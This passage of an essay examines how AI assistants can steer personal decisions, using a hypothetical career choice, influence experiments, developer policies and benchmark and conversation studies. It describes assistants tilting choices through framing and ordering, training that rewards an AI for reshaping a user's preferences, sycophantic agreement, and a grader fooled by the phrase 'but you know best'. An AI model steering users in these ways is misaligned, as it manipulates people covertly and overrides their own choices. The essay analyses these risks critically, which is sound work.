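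A standing instruction is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a specific one. Dana may have ticked "handle my applications" two years ago, when the applications were for summer jobs. People may also come to delegate a great deal by habit, asking an AI about a quarrel on Monday and a job on Friday, without ever making the single clear choice that the argument for delegation relies on. Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice and found that seeing the chatbot as useful and feeling close to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalised. They also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. An assistant could let standing permissions expire, so that Dana would have to choose deliberately to delegate decisions about her career.

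## Experiments on influence: how an assistant can steer a choice it leaves open

Suppose Dana does not permit her assistant to choose for her. She reads its summaries, talks the decision over with it for a few weeks, and then sends one of the two letters herself. The assistant has followed the strict rule, since it never picked or recommended a career, but it may still have affected which letter she sent.

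### Ways to tilt a choice

An assistant can influence a choice by leaving out an option. If it lists the law school and the studio but not a part-time law degree that would let Dana keep designing, she may never consider the option that suits her best. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, start from earlier research showing that defaults and the order of options also affect what people do. An assistant could therefore steer Dana toward law by putting it at the top of every summary, or by filling in the law school's form and leaving the studio's blank.

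The assistant also has to describe the two lives, and its descriptions can steer her. It might describe law through a scene in which a family keeps its flat because of her, and design only by a job title and a salary band. Its questions can steer her too. Asking "How would you pay rent as a junior designer?" rather than "Which would you miss more?" makes her think about money.

A brochure could do most of this, but an assistant can also choose when to raise a subject and remember things about her. It could bring up law on the evening after someone at the studio harshly criticized her sketches. It might have stored her remark in January that she was afraid of being poor, but nothing about the weekend in February when she forgot to eat because she was drawing. Every later conversation would then start from a picture of Dana as slightly frightened. The assistant could do all of this without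 saying anything false, and without anyone wanting her to be a lawyer.

### Why a small push matters most to someone who is torn

Suppose we score 1,000 people on how strongly they prefer law to design, with negative scores for those who prefer design. If the scores are spread evenly from −50 to +50, a two-point push toward law changes the choice of only about 20 people, those who started between −2 and 0. If the scores are spread evenly from −5 to +5, the same push changes about 200 choices.

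Someone who believes in parity will reject the single scale. But Dana's choice could still be easy to shift, even if her judgment about which career is better is not. The small-improvement test suggests that an extra $500 wouldn't settle that judgment, yet she still has to send a letter by March. If her reasons don't determine which letter she sends, something else will, perhaps her mood or the form that the assistant has already filled in.

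The push would also be hard to detect afterwards. If either career would have suited these people, those whom an assistant steered should end up about as satisfied as everyone else, so a survey of their happiness ten years later would not reveal the steering. Regret is no better a guide, since by then Dana would have a lawyer's friends and interests and might be glad of how things went. She might resent the steering, but only if she learned of it.

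So far this is only an argument. If it is right, the same push will change more choices among torn people than among people with a strong preference. Levitt's coin tosses fit this prediction, since a coin toss is no reason to prefer either option, yet it determined the choice for roughly one in nine people with an important decision. Jakesch and colleagues also cite research suggesting that algorithms influence people more as decisions get harder and more uncertain. A proper test would give both groups the same push on the same choice, which none of the experiments below does.

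### Influence without a recommendation

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it to generate arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad, and did not tell the participants.

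People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Yet people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its suggestions. Few of them noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% called its suggestions unbalanced.

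The researchers deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so the result shows what is possible more than what is typical. One explanation they offer is that people without firm attitudes may work out what they think from what they find themselves writing. If an assistant finishes Dana's sentences about why she wants to be a lawyer, she may read them back and take them as evidence that she wants to be one.

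An assistant told to take sides is an easy case. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the strict rule, in which the assistant was told not to. The researchers randomly assigned 200 US adults to chat with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. They told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend an action, advocate a value or settle the question. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas, with AI only for the second, and filled in a questionnaire about values after each. In one dilemma, which was close to Dana's, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer and his stepfather wants him to study law.

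Compared with the readers, the people who chatted shifted toward personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire with six-point ratings. Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction. The shift had disappeared by the next dilemma. People's ratings of their chatbot didn't predict how far they had moved.

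The chats also took people almost four minutes longer than reading did, so the extra thinking, rather than anything the chatbots wrote, may have caused the shift. The participants were advising strangers, and the researchers didn't score which option they recommended, so nobody knows whether the advice changed along with the values. Caring more about achievement might move Dana towards law if she sees it as the prestigious career, but it could easily move her towards the studio if she dreams of winning design prizes.

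The shift faded quickly, but this is only partly reassuring, because Dana could accept an offer at the end of a conversation, before the effect wears off.

### Assistants that argue for an answer

The experiment closest to a choice between options on a par is *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In it, 240 Americans with some investing experience ranked three drug companies that the researchers had picked as comparably good long-term investments. Each participant then talked to an AI that argued for a particular ranking, while occasionally reminding them that the decision was their own, and ranked the companies again. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance and rotated through all six possible orders, so no company got more support than another.

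The AI used the same evidence with everyone, but for half the participants it tied its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, income and values. In that group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. People who heard the personal arguments also moved further toward the AI's ranking. They recognised that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as any more correct or trustworthy.

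An investor's age and income are generally good reasons to prefer some shares to others, but the AI used those details to support whichever ranking it happened to have. An assistant that can use Dana's fear of being poor to argue for law can probably also use her love of drawing to argue for the studio, and both arguments will seem to be about her.

The personal details changed people's rankings but didn't measurably change how likely they said they were to invest in each company. Perhaps the details decided close choices without changing anyone's opinion much, which would fit the argument about small pushes, or perhaps the effect was just shallow. The task included no clearly worse company for comparison, so it can't show that people were easier to sway because the options were close.

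Matching the AI's tone to the investor's personality had no reliable effect. Similarly, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 360 people, a chatbot's personality changed how people saw it and how they felt, but not what they donated. What an assistant knows about Dana may therefore matter more than how charmingly it writes.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports an exploratory experiment with 336 people on US defence spending. Chatbots gave everyone the same accurate facts but framed them in terms of either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. A single conversation shifted people's attitudes, but a frame that clashed with someone's own values tended to backfire. If this happens on other subjects, people with settled ideals have some protection against an assistant that appeals to values that clash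 with theirs. Dana has less protection because she holds both sets of values, so an appeal to either will sound like her own thinking.

Some effects outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it argued for leniency. Both changes were still there two weeks later, and ratings hardly moved after neutral chats.

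The sample was small, and only 26 people had any ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them twice. The researchers report checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers inferred from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but the evidence is rather indirect.

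The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, most of them about British policy, with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. It also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a fundraiser raised it by about 7.

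The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

The size of the effect on policy attitudes is a poor guide to how far an assistant could move someone between two ideals. A voter may support a policy because she thinks it will shorten hospital queues, and new facts bear directly on that. Dana has already looked up most of what she can, so a flood of claims may sway her less. But she also has less to check a suggestion against. If her assistant remarks that she seems most alive when she is arguing a case, she can't look that up as she could a claim about queues. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers with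 a side to argue, while her assistant may have known her for years and appear to have no side.

Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with participants after 5 to 10 months. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the money from the original one. Dana's enthusiasm for law might fade just as much by autumn, but she would already have turned down the studio in March.

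### How training can reward steering

Developers often train assistants to give replies that people approve of. An assistant trained this way could learn to steer Dana even if nobody at the company cared what she did for a living, because her approval depends on what she wants, and its replies can change that.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem by extending the Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI making decisions. In the usual model, the system takes an action in some state, moves to a new state and earns a reward under a fixed rule. The paper allows the rule to change, including as a result of the system's own actions. The same event can then earn different scores, depending on whether it is judged by the person's preferences before or after the change.

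Suppose Dana rates her assistant out of ten each month. While she is torn, she gives it 6. If it starts encouraging law, she finds this irritating and gives it 5 for two months. Then she comes to want law wholeheartedly and gives it 9, because there are plenty of courses and contacts for it to find. Design has fewer openings, so if it had encouraged design instead she would end up giving it 7. Over a year, the totals are:

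- Leave her alone: 12 × 6 = 72
- Encourage design: (2 × 5) + (10 × 7) = 80
- Encourage law: (2 × 5) + (10 × 9) = 100

Training that selects for the highest total would favour encouraging her towards law. Yudkowsky found the same fault in an AI that follows "Do what I want", but here it can arise without the assistant planning to change her, as long as training reinforces whatever habits happened to score well.

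An assistant scored on each reply, rather than on a whole year, has less to gain from irritating her for two months. It may learn to agree with her instead. If she mentions law on Monday and it responds warmly, she may be more likely to mention it again on Tuesday. The assistant could turn a passing mood into what she took for a settled preference, even though it favoured no career itself.

A better score is hard to define. If the later Dana judges the result and she is a contented lawyer, she will approve of the influence that made her one. If only the present Dana's wishes count, the assistant may have to treat any change in them as a loss, even one caused by an inspiring day in court. If every possible Dana has to approve, the assistant can hardly arrange that day in court. The 2024 paper compares eight definitions of alignment and shows that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence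 or be too cautious to use. These results are about models, so they show that an incentive to steer can exist, but not that any assistant on the market has acted on it.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge", argue that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at the front, and people will take more of whatever is there. Thaler and Sunstein think that since the manager can't avoid influencing what people eat, she may as well help them eat well.

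Their premise seems right, but the conclusion depends on the manager knowing that fruit is better than cake. If law and design are on a par, Dana's assistant has no better option to put first. The fact that it can't avoid influencing her is then a reason to keep the influence small and balanced, and doesn't entitle it to steer her toward either one.

Customers can also see how a cafeteria is laid out, and they all see the same layout. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a less visible kind of influence, which *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2017) treats as a form of regulation. Software finds patterns people couldn't otherwise observe and uses them to steer their attention and decisions in directions its designers prefer. An assistant that rearranges itself for each user fits this description. Dana can't compare the layout she sees with anyone else's, and it may be different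 tomorrow.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) examines hidden influence, including advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling in elections. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An assistant that learned Dana gives in when she is tired, and saved its remarks about law for midnight, would fit this definition. If it instead always listed design first because it sorted careers alphabetically, it would not be manipulating her, since it would exploit no weakness of hers in particular, but the order could still change what she chose. A rule against manipulation would therefore still permit a lot of steering.

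Thaler and Sunstein's point holds for any single conversation, because Dana has to read something first, but a million users don't all have to read the same thing first. A designer can vary the presentation so that the pushes roughly cancel out across users, which they wouldn't if law always came first. A slant that nobody intended is a harder problem. Rahman, Sadek and Desai told three chatbots to favour nothing, and the people who used them all moved the same way. Unless the extra minutes explain that shift, varying the order of the options wouldn't remove it.

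### Remedies, and an audit that reverses the order

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive. Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite a study of slanted writing assistants in which warnings didn't reduce the effect. The investors whose rankings moved most knew that the AI was using their personal details. But these disclosures are vague, and a specific one might help more. If Dana were told that the assistant had given her nine advantages of law this month and three of design, she could ask for six more advantages of design.

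Equal treatment would mean making the same number of claims about each career and asking the same kinds of question. This is a sensible precaution, as are short replies, because the volume of claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. But it is easy to overdo. If the studio is about to go bankrupt, an assistant that searches for a matching drawback in law misleads her. Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal force, since one sentence about debt may outweigh five about typography.

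Randomising the order keeps an assistant from pushing all its users the same way, but the order can still decide the matter for one of them. That person's career has in effect been chosen at random without her knowing. For a choice this important, the assistant could show Dana both orders on different days and let her notice whether her answer changes.

A developer can measure the effect of order by reversing it. Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 people who are torn between law and design and another 1,000 who already clearly prefer law. A random half of each group uses the assistant with law listed first, and the other half with design listed first. The results might look like this:

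| Group | Chose law when law came first | Chose law when design came first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 290 of 500 (58%) | 230 of 500 (46%) | 12 points |
| Clearly prefer law | 455 of 500 (91%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 1 point |

Among people who were torn, the order seems to have settled the choice for about 12 in 100, though allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 6 and 18. Including the second group makes the experiment a test of the argument about small pushes as well as an audit. The effect of order was 11 points larger among torn people than in the second group, with a likely range of about 4 to 18, so these invented results would support the claim that torn people are easier to steer. A shift of 12 points in both groups would have been evidence against the argument.

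The audit would miss any slant that stays the same when the order changes. If the assistant describes law vividly wherever it appears on the list, 70% of torn users might choose law in both halves, and the audit would show no effect. An auditor could catch this by using the method of the share-ranking experiment and swapping the descriptions as well as the order, so that for half the users design gets the vivid scene and the longer list of claims. A comparison group with no assistant would also help. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with each participant making some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one that encourages whatever the participant is leaning toward.

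Even the fuller audit could miss encouragement of that kind. If the assistant reinforces whichever way each person happens to be leaning, it will push about as many torn people toward design as toward law, and the totals will look balanced. To detect this, the auditor would have to record which way each person leaned at the start and count how many changed their minds. An afternoon-long audit also can't measure what an assistant does with two years of memories. And no audit can count the people who would have taken the part-time degree if anyone had mentioned it.

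The auditor also couldn't tell Dana whether she was one of the 12 in 100. People whose choice depended on the order look the same as people who would have chosen that career either way. Dana can't test her own case by reading the list in a different order, because she has already seen it.

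## Deployed assistants: developers' rules and what conversations show

Dana can't audit her assistant herself, but she can read what its developer wants it to do when someone brings it a decision like hers, and compare that with how models have behaved in tests and real conversations.

### OpenAI's rule about break-ups

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer". It should ask questions and go through the pros and cons with them. The company promised new behaviour soon for "high-stakes personal decisions".

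This is close to the strict rule, since ChatGPT would help Dana think about law and design without saying which to choose. But a rule that depends on high stakes also covers choices people aren't torn about. Suppose a woman's boyfriend has twice emptied her bank account. She has already decided to leave him and asks ChatGPT whether she should, mainly for encouragement. A balanced list of pros and cons could make her doubt a good decision.

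The rule also doesn't cover small choices that add up. Spending one evening on work messages is not a high-stakes decision, so the rule would never apply to the father who misses 1,500 bedtimes. OpenAI introduced break reminders in the same statement, but they appear during long sessions, and he may need only a few seconds each evening to say yes.

OpenAI's reason seems to differ from Chang's as well. It announced the rule alongside plans to detect emotional distress and dependency, and after withdrawing an update that had made the model too agreeable. This suggests it was worried about giving bad advice to fragile people. If so, OpenAI could reasonably drop the rule once its models gave good advice and could tell who was fragile. Someone who thinks Dana should choose because the choice helps make her who she is would still keep the rule.

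The rule also covers only what ChatGPT says. In the same statement, OpenAI promoted an agent that can book a doctor's appointment, summarise an inbox or plan a birthday party, but it didn't extend the break-up rule to tasks like these. An assistant could therefore decline to tell Dana which career to choose, then treat her request to "sort out my applications" as a routine task.

### The Model Spec

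OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. When OpenAI announced a new version in February 2025, it wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda, but also give critical feedback when appropriate.

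These aims are mostly compatible in Dana's case. An assistant can tell her that her budget leaves out the bar exam fees, or that her portfolio is thin, without telling her what to become. The ban on agendas offers limited protection, because an assistant can have a slant that nobody intended, as the three chatbots told to favour nothing may have had.

OpenAI also wants users and developers to be able to customise its models within limits it sets. This suits Dana if she wants a blunt opinion. But a company that builds a careers app on an OpenAI model might want every user to get a recommendation, and Dana might not want one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions, so her protection would depend partly on whose instruction ranks higher. The principle lets Dana waive her right to decide, but doesn't let the company that sells her the app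 do so for her.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and honesty about what a model can do, but none specifically on personal decisions. The change on premises could still matter to Dana. If she writes, "Since I'm not really creative, should I take the law place?", an assistant can question whether she really isn't creative without telling her whether to take the place.

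Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has a comparable document that it calls a constitution. Such documents inform the public. According to *Who's in Charge?*, developers often also use them to generate training examples, although human ratings still play a central part in training.

### How models answer when someone insists

A developer's rules are evidence of what it intends, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested how models behave. To test deferral, they had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 messages from imaginary users and grade them for quality. They kept the best 2,000, sorted these into 500 groups of similar messages and took one from each group. In early trials, the models consistently handed the decision back, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The scores therefore show how well a model keeps deferring under pressure, and may understate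 how often it would defer to someone who simply asked.

Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault on a list. The average marks, as percentages, were:

| Developer | Average score for deferring important decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

A model could score 60% by losing four points on every reply, or by doing perfectly on some and very badly on others, so the score doesn't mean that it handed back six decisions in ten.

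Models from the same company also differed widely. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% and o3 scored 48.8%, so Dana would have learned little from knowing that OpenAI made her assistant. o3 also did the marking, which could have inflated its own score, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked most of the same models and agreed closely with o3 on this test, at 0.93 out of a possible 1.

The scores are already old. The newest models in the test were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the OpenAI models also came out before the company's statement about break-ups, so its low average is not a measure of whether it kept its promise. Newer models don't necessarily defer more. On a separate test of whether a model would decline to act as someone's partner or financial adviser, several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but the Claude 4 models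 scored between 12% and 24%.

Anthropic's models were the best at leaving decisions with the user, but they came last on another test, which measured whether models respect a user's unusual values. The imaginary users had an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and had to choose between it and something conventional like money. The researchers checked whether the model accepted the odd value or pushed the user toward the conventional option. Anthropic's models scored 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's and 52.0% for xAI's.

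Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that xAI's results reflect a habit of following instructions. An obedient model accepts a user's values and also makes her decision when she tells it to. A model trained to push back may refuse to make the decision but also challenge her values. Such an assistant could decline to pick a career for Dana and still talk her out of her reasons for liking one. The evidence for this is indirect, because a model that objects to turning down money over palindromes may not object to graphic design.

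### A week of conversations with Claude

The test used invented people who each sent a single message, but real users also bring such questions to chatbots. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentions "deeply personal decisions", including life advice and coaching, but gives no figures. *Who's in Charge?* reports figures from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

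Two of its four authors, including the one who ran the analysis, worked at Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations to protect people's privacy.

They call a value judgment distorted when it isn't true to the person's values, and an action distorted when it goes against them. A transcript rarely reveals those values, so the researchers measured the potential for distortion. This depends on how far the user hands over judgments of right and wrong, or decisions that involve their values. At the lowest level, the AI helps the user clarify their own values and goals. At the highest, the user systematically hands over such judgments, or hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

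| What the user hands over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates, from Anthropic's own summary of the study, measure how often people hand things over to the assistant, whether or not they come to harm. Asking "should I send this now?" is enough for a mild rating.

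When the researchers included a third category for distorted beliefs, moderate and severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with below 1% in education and career. The lower rate is weak evidence about cases like Dana's, because education and career made up about 38% of all conversations, and many of those were probably about coursework or the wording of a CV. A small number of people asking which career to choose would hardly affect the rate. Among conversations in which users handed over decisions to a moderate or severe degree, careers were the second most common subject after personal relationships.

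Some of the summaries describe extreme delegation. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, chose the emojis and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. The users came back for the next instruction, sometimes more than a hundred times. Anthropic stresses that users asked for this and that Claude went along with it rather than steering them. The danger is therefore a little different from what the influence experiments measured. *Who's in Charge?* also accepts that deferring to someone isn't wrong in itself.

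About 1 conversation in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgments in that week's conversations, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. If Dana decided after five years as a lawyer that Claude had talked her into the career, she would be unlikely to reopen the old chat and say so.

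### What the records leave out

Anthropic illustrates distorted values with someone deciding whether to quit a job. After talking to Claude, this person starts to care more about titles and pay than about creative fulfilment, which is what they actually value. The example works because the person has already settled on creative fulfilment. Dana, however, values both security and creative work. If Claude drew her toward security, nobody could say it had moved her away from her own values, since those values might not rule out either career. The study's definition of harm therefore suits a person with a settled ideal better than one choosing between two. Its measure of handing over still applies to Dana, because it doesn't require anyone to know which career she really wants.

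The ratings are also less exact than they appear in the table. The researchers report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. But for decisions and actions, Claude rated about fifty conversations moderate for every one it rated severe. If one in fifty of those moderate conversations was actually severe, the severe rate would double.

Another limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own product with its own model. It published unflattering results, which counts in its favour, and the researchers released their instructions to the classifier so that others could use them on different assistants. Even so, when Claude rates conversations, it may miss the same problems it misses when giving advice, such as treating the better-paid career as the sensible one.

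The biggest gap is that transcripts don't record what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose 1,000 people like Dana ask Claude which career to choose, it tells them all to choose law, and 700 do. If 650 would have chosen law anyway, Claude changed 50 careers, but if 400 would have, it changed 300. The conversations could look the same in both cases. Transcripts are good evidence of how often people ask for a decision and what sort of answer they get, but measuring the answer's effect requires a comparison group.

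They also come from single conversations. The father's request to open his messages would look harmless on any one evening the researchers sampled. The researchers recognise this limitation and suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships. They also suggest that an assistant that remembered a user's values would be less likely to distort them. Remembering could help the father if he has said that bedtime matters to him, but it could hurt Dana if the assistant remembers only one of her two ideals.

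### Whether people like being told what to do

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had made a distorted value judgment or taken a distorted action.

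Anthropic calls this a reversal, which suggests that people enjoy being told what to do and then regret it. But the signs the researchers looked for often included regret, so low ratings are to be expected in those cases. Someone who followed Claude's advice and was glad of it might leave no sign. The ratings are decent evidence that people, at least those who leave ratings, like getting a verdict at the time, but weak evidence about how most people feel later.

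If people like verdicts, training on their approval could reward assistants for giving them, much as it could reward steering. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a reward model built from people's choices between replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest hardly changed the share that took over. This preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, didn't strongly favour verdicts, but training an assistant with it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from giving them either.

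The Claude model that graded these replies sometimes gave different grades to the same advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant to score well with such a grader might end up with one that told Dana to choose law, added that the decision was hers, and was graded as having left the choice to her.

### The complaint that deferral is evasive

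Many people who ask for an opinion want one. Dana may have spent months weighing law against design, and a reply that asks what matters most to her could feel like starting again. If the same assistant has told her which laptop to buy and which flat to rent, its reluctance to give an opinion this time will seem evasive. It may also seem paternalistic, because it implies that she can't hear an opinion and reject it. OpenAI wants its models to respect users' freedom, and asking for a frank view is one way to use that freedom.

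Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants that score lower on their tests, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. For example, their test of deferral gives a model a high mark for turning away someone who has just explained that she is too stressed to decide. That is sometimes the right response, but it would be hard to like a friend who always responded that way.

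*Who's in Charge?* points out that a doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how she understands her health, so the doctor could easily override what she wants. Medicine has dealt with this through ethical training and respect for patients' autonomy, and doctors still make recommendations. But a doctor usually knows more than the patient about which treatment works, while an assistant has no similar expertise in whether Dana should be an advocate or a designer. It may know more than she does about loan repayments or the job market, and it should tell her what it knows.

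An opinion can also be useful even when it's wrong. If an assistant tells Dana to take the law place and she feels disappointed, she has learned something she might not have learned from another list of pros and cons. She can also argue with an open recommendation more easily than with a slanted summary, since few of the people who wrote with a slanted assistant noticed the slant.

There are still good reasons to help people think instead of giving them a verdict. When someone asks about a break-up, the assistant has usually heard only one side. The researchers found Claude calling users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on such accounts. A more cautious reply would not have been evasive, because Claude didn't know what the partners were like. Many users also seem ready to act on the advice they get, as most people in the UK trial of personal advice said they had. And someone who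 asks for a verdict on her career because she is exhausted gets immediate relief, but she may live with the choice for decades.

The complaint is convincing against an assistant that asks questions to avoid saying what it thinks. If the woman whose boyfriend emptied her account asks whether she should leave, the assistant can tell her plainly that he has stolen from her twice and that her reasons for leaving are good. If Dana's plan depends on the studio holding her place for three years, the assistant should tell her that this is very unlikely. It can say both things without choosing an ideal for either of them. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come before any concern about their autonomy.

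The complaint is weaker when more facts wouldn't help and Dana asks, "Which would you choose for me?" Under the strict rule, the assistant should at least explain why it won't answer, and not pretend that one more question will settle the matter. Under the rule that allows recommendations on request, it could say it would pick law if security mattered to her as much as it seemed to in January, and design if she felt as she did in February. This answers her question but leaves her to decide which month better reflects what she wants. Before answering, the assistant could ask her to write down which way she is leaning, so that she has a record of what she wanted before she heard its opinion.
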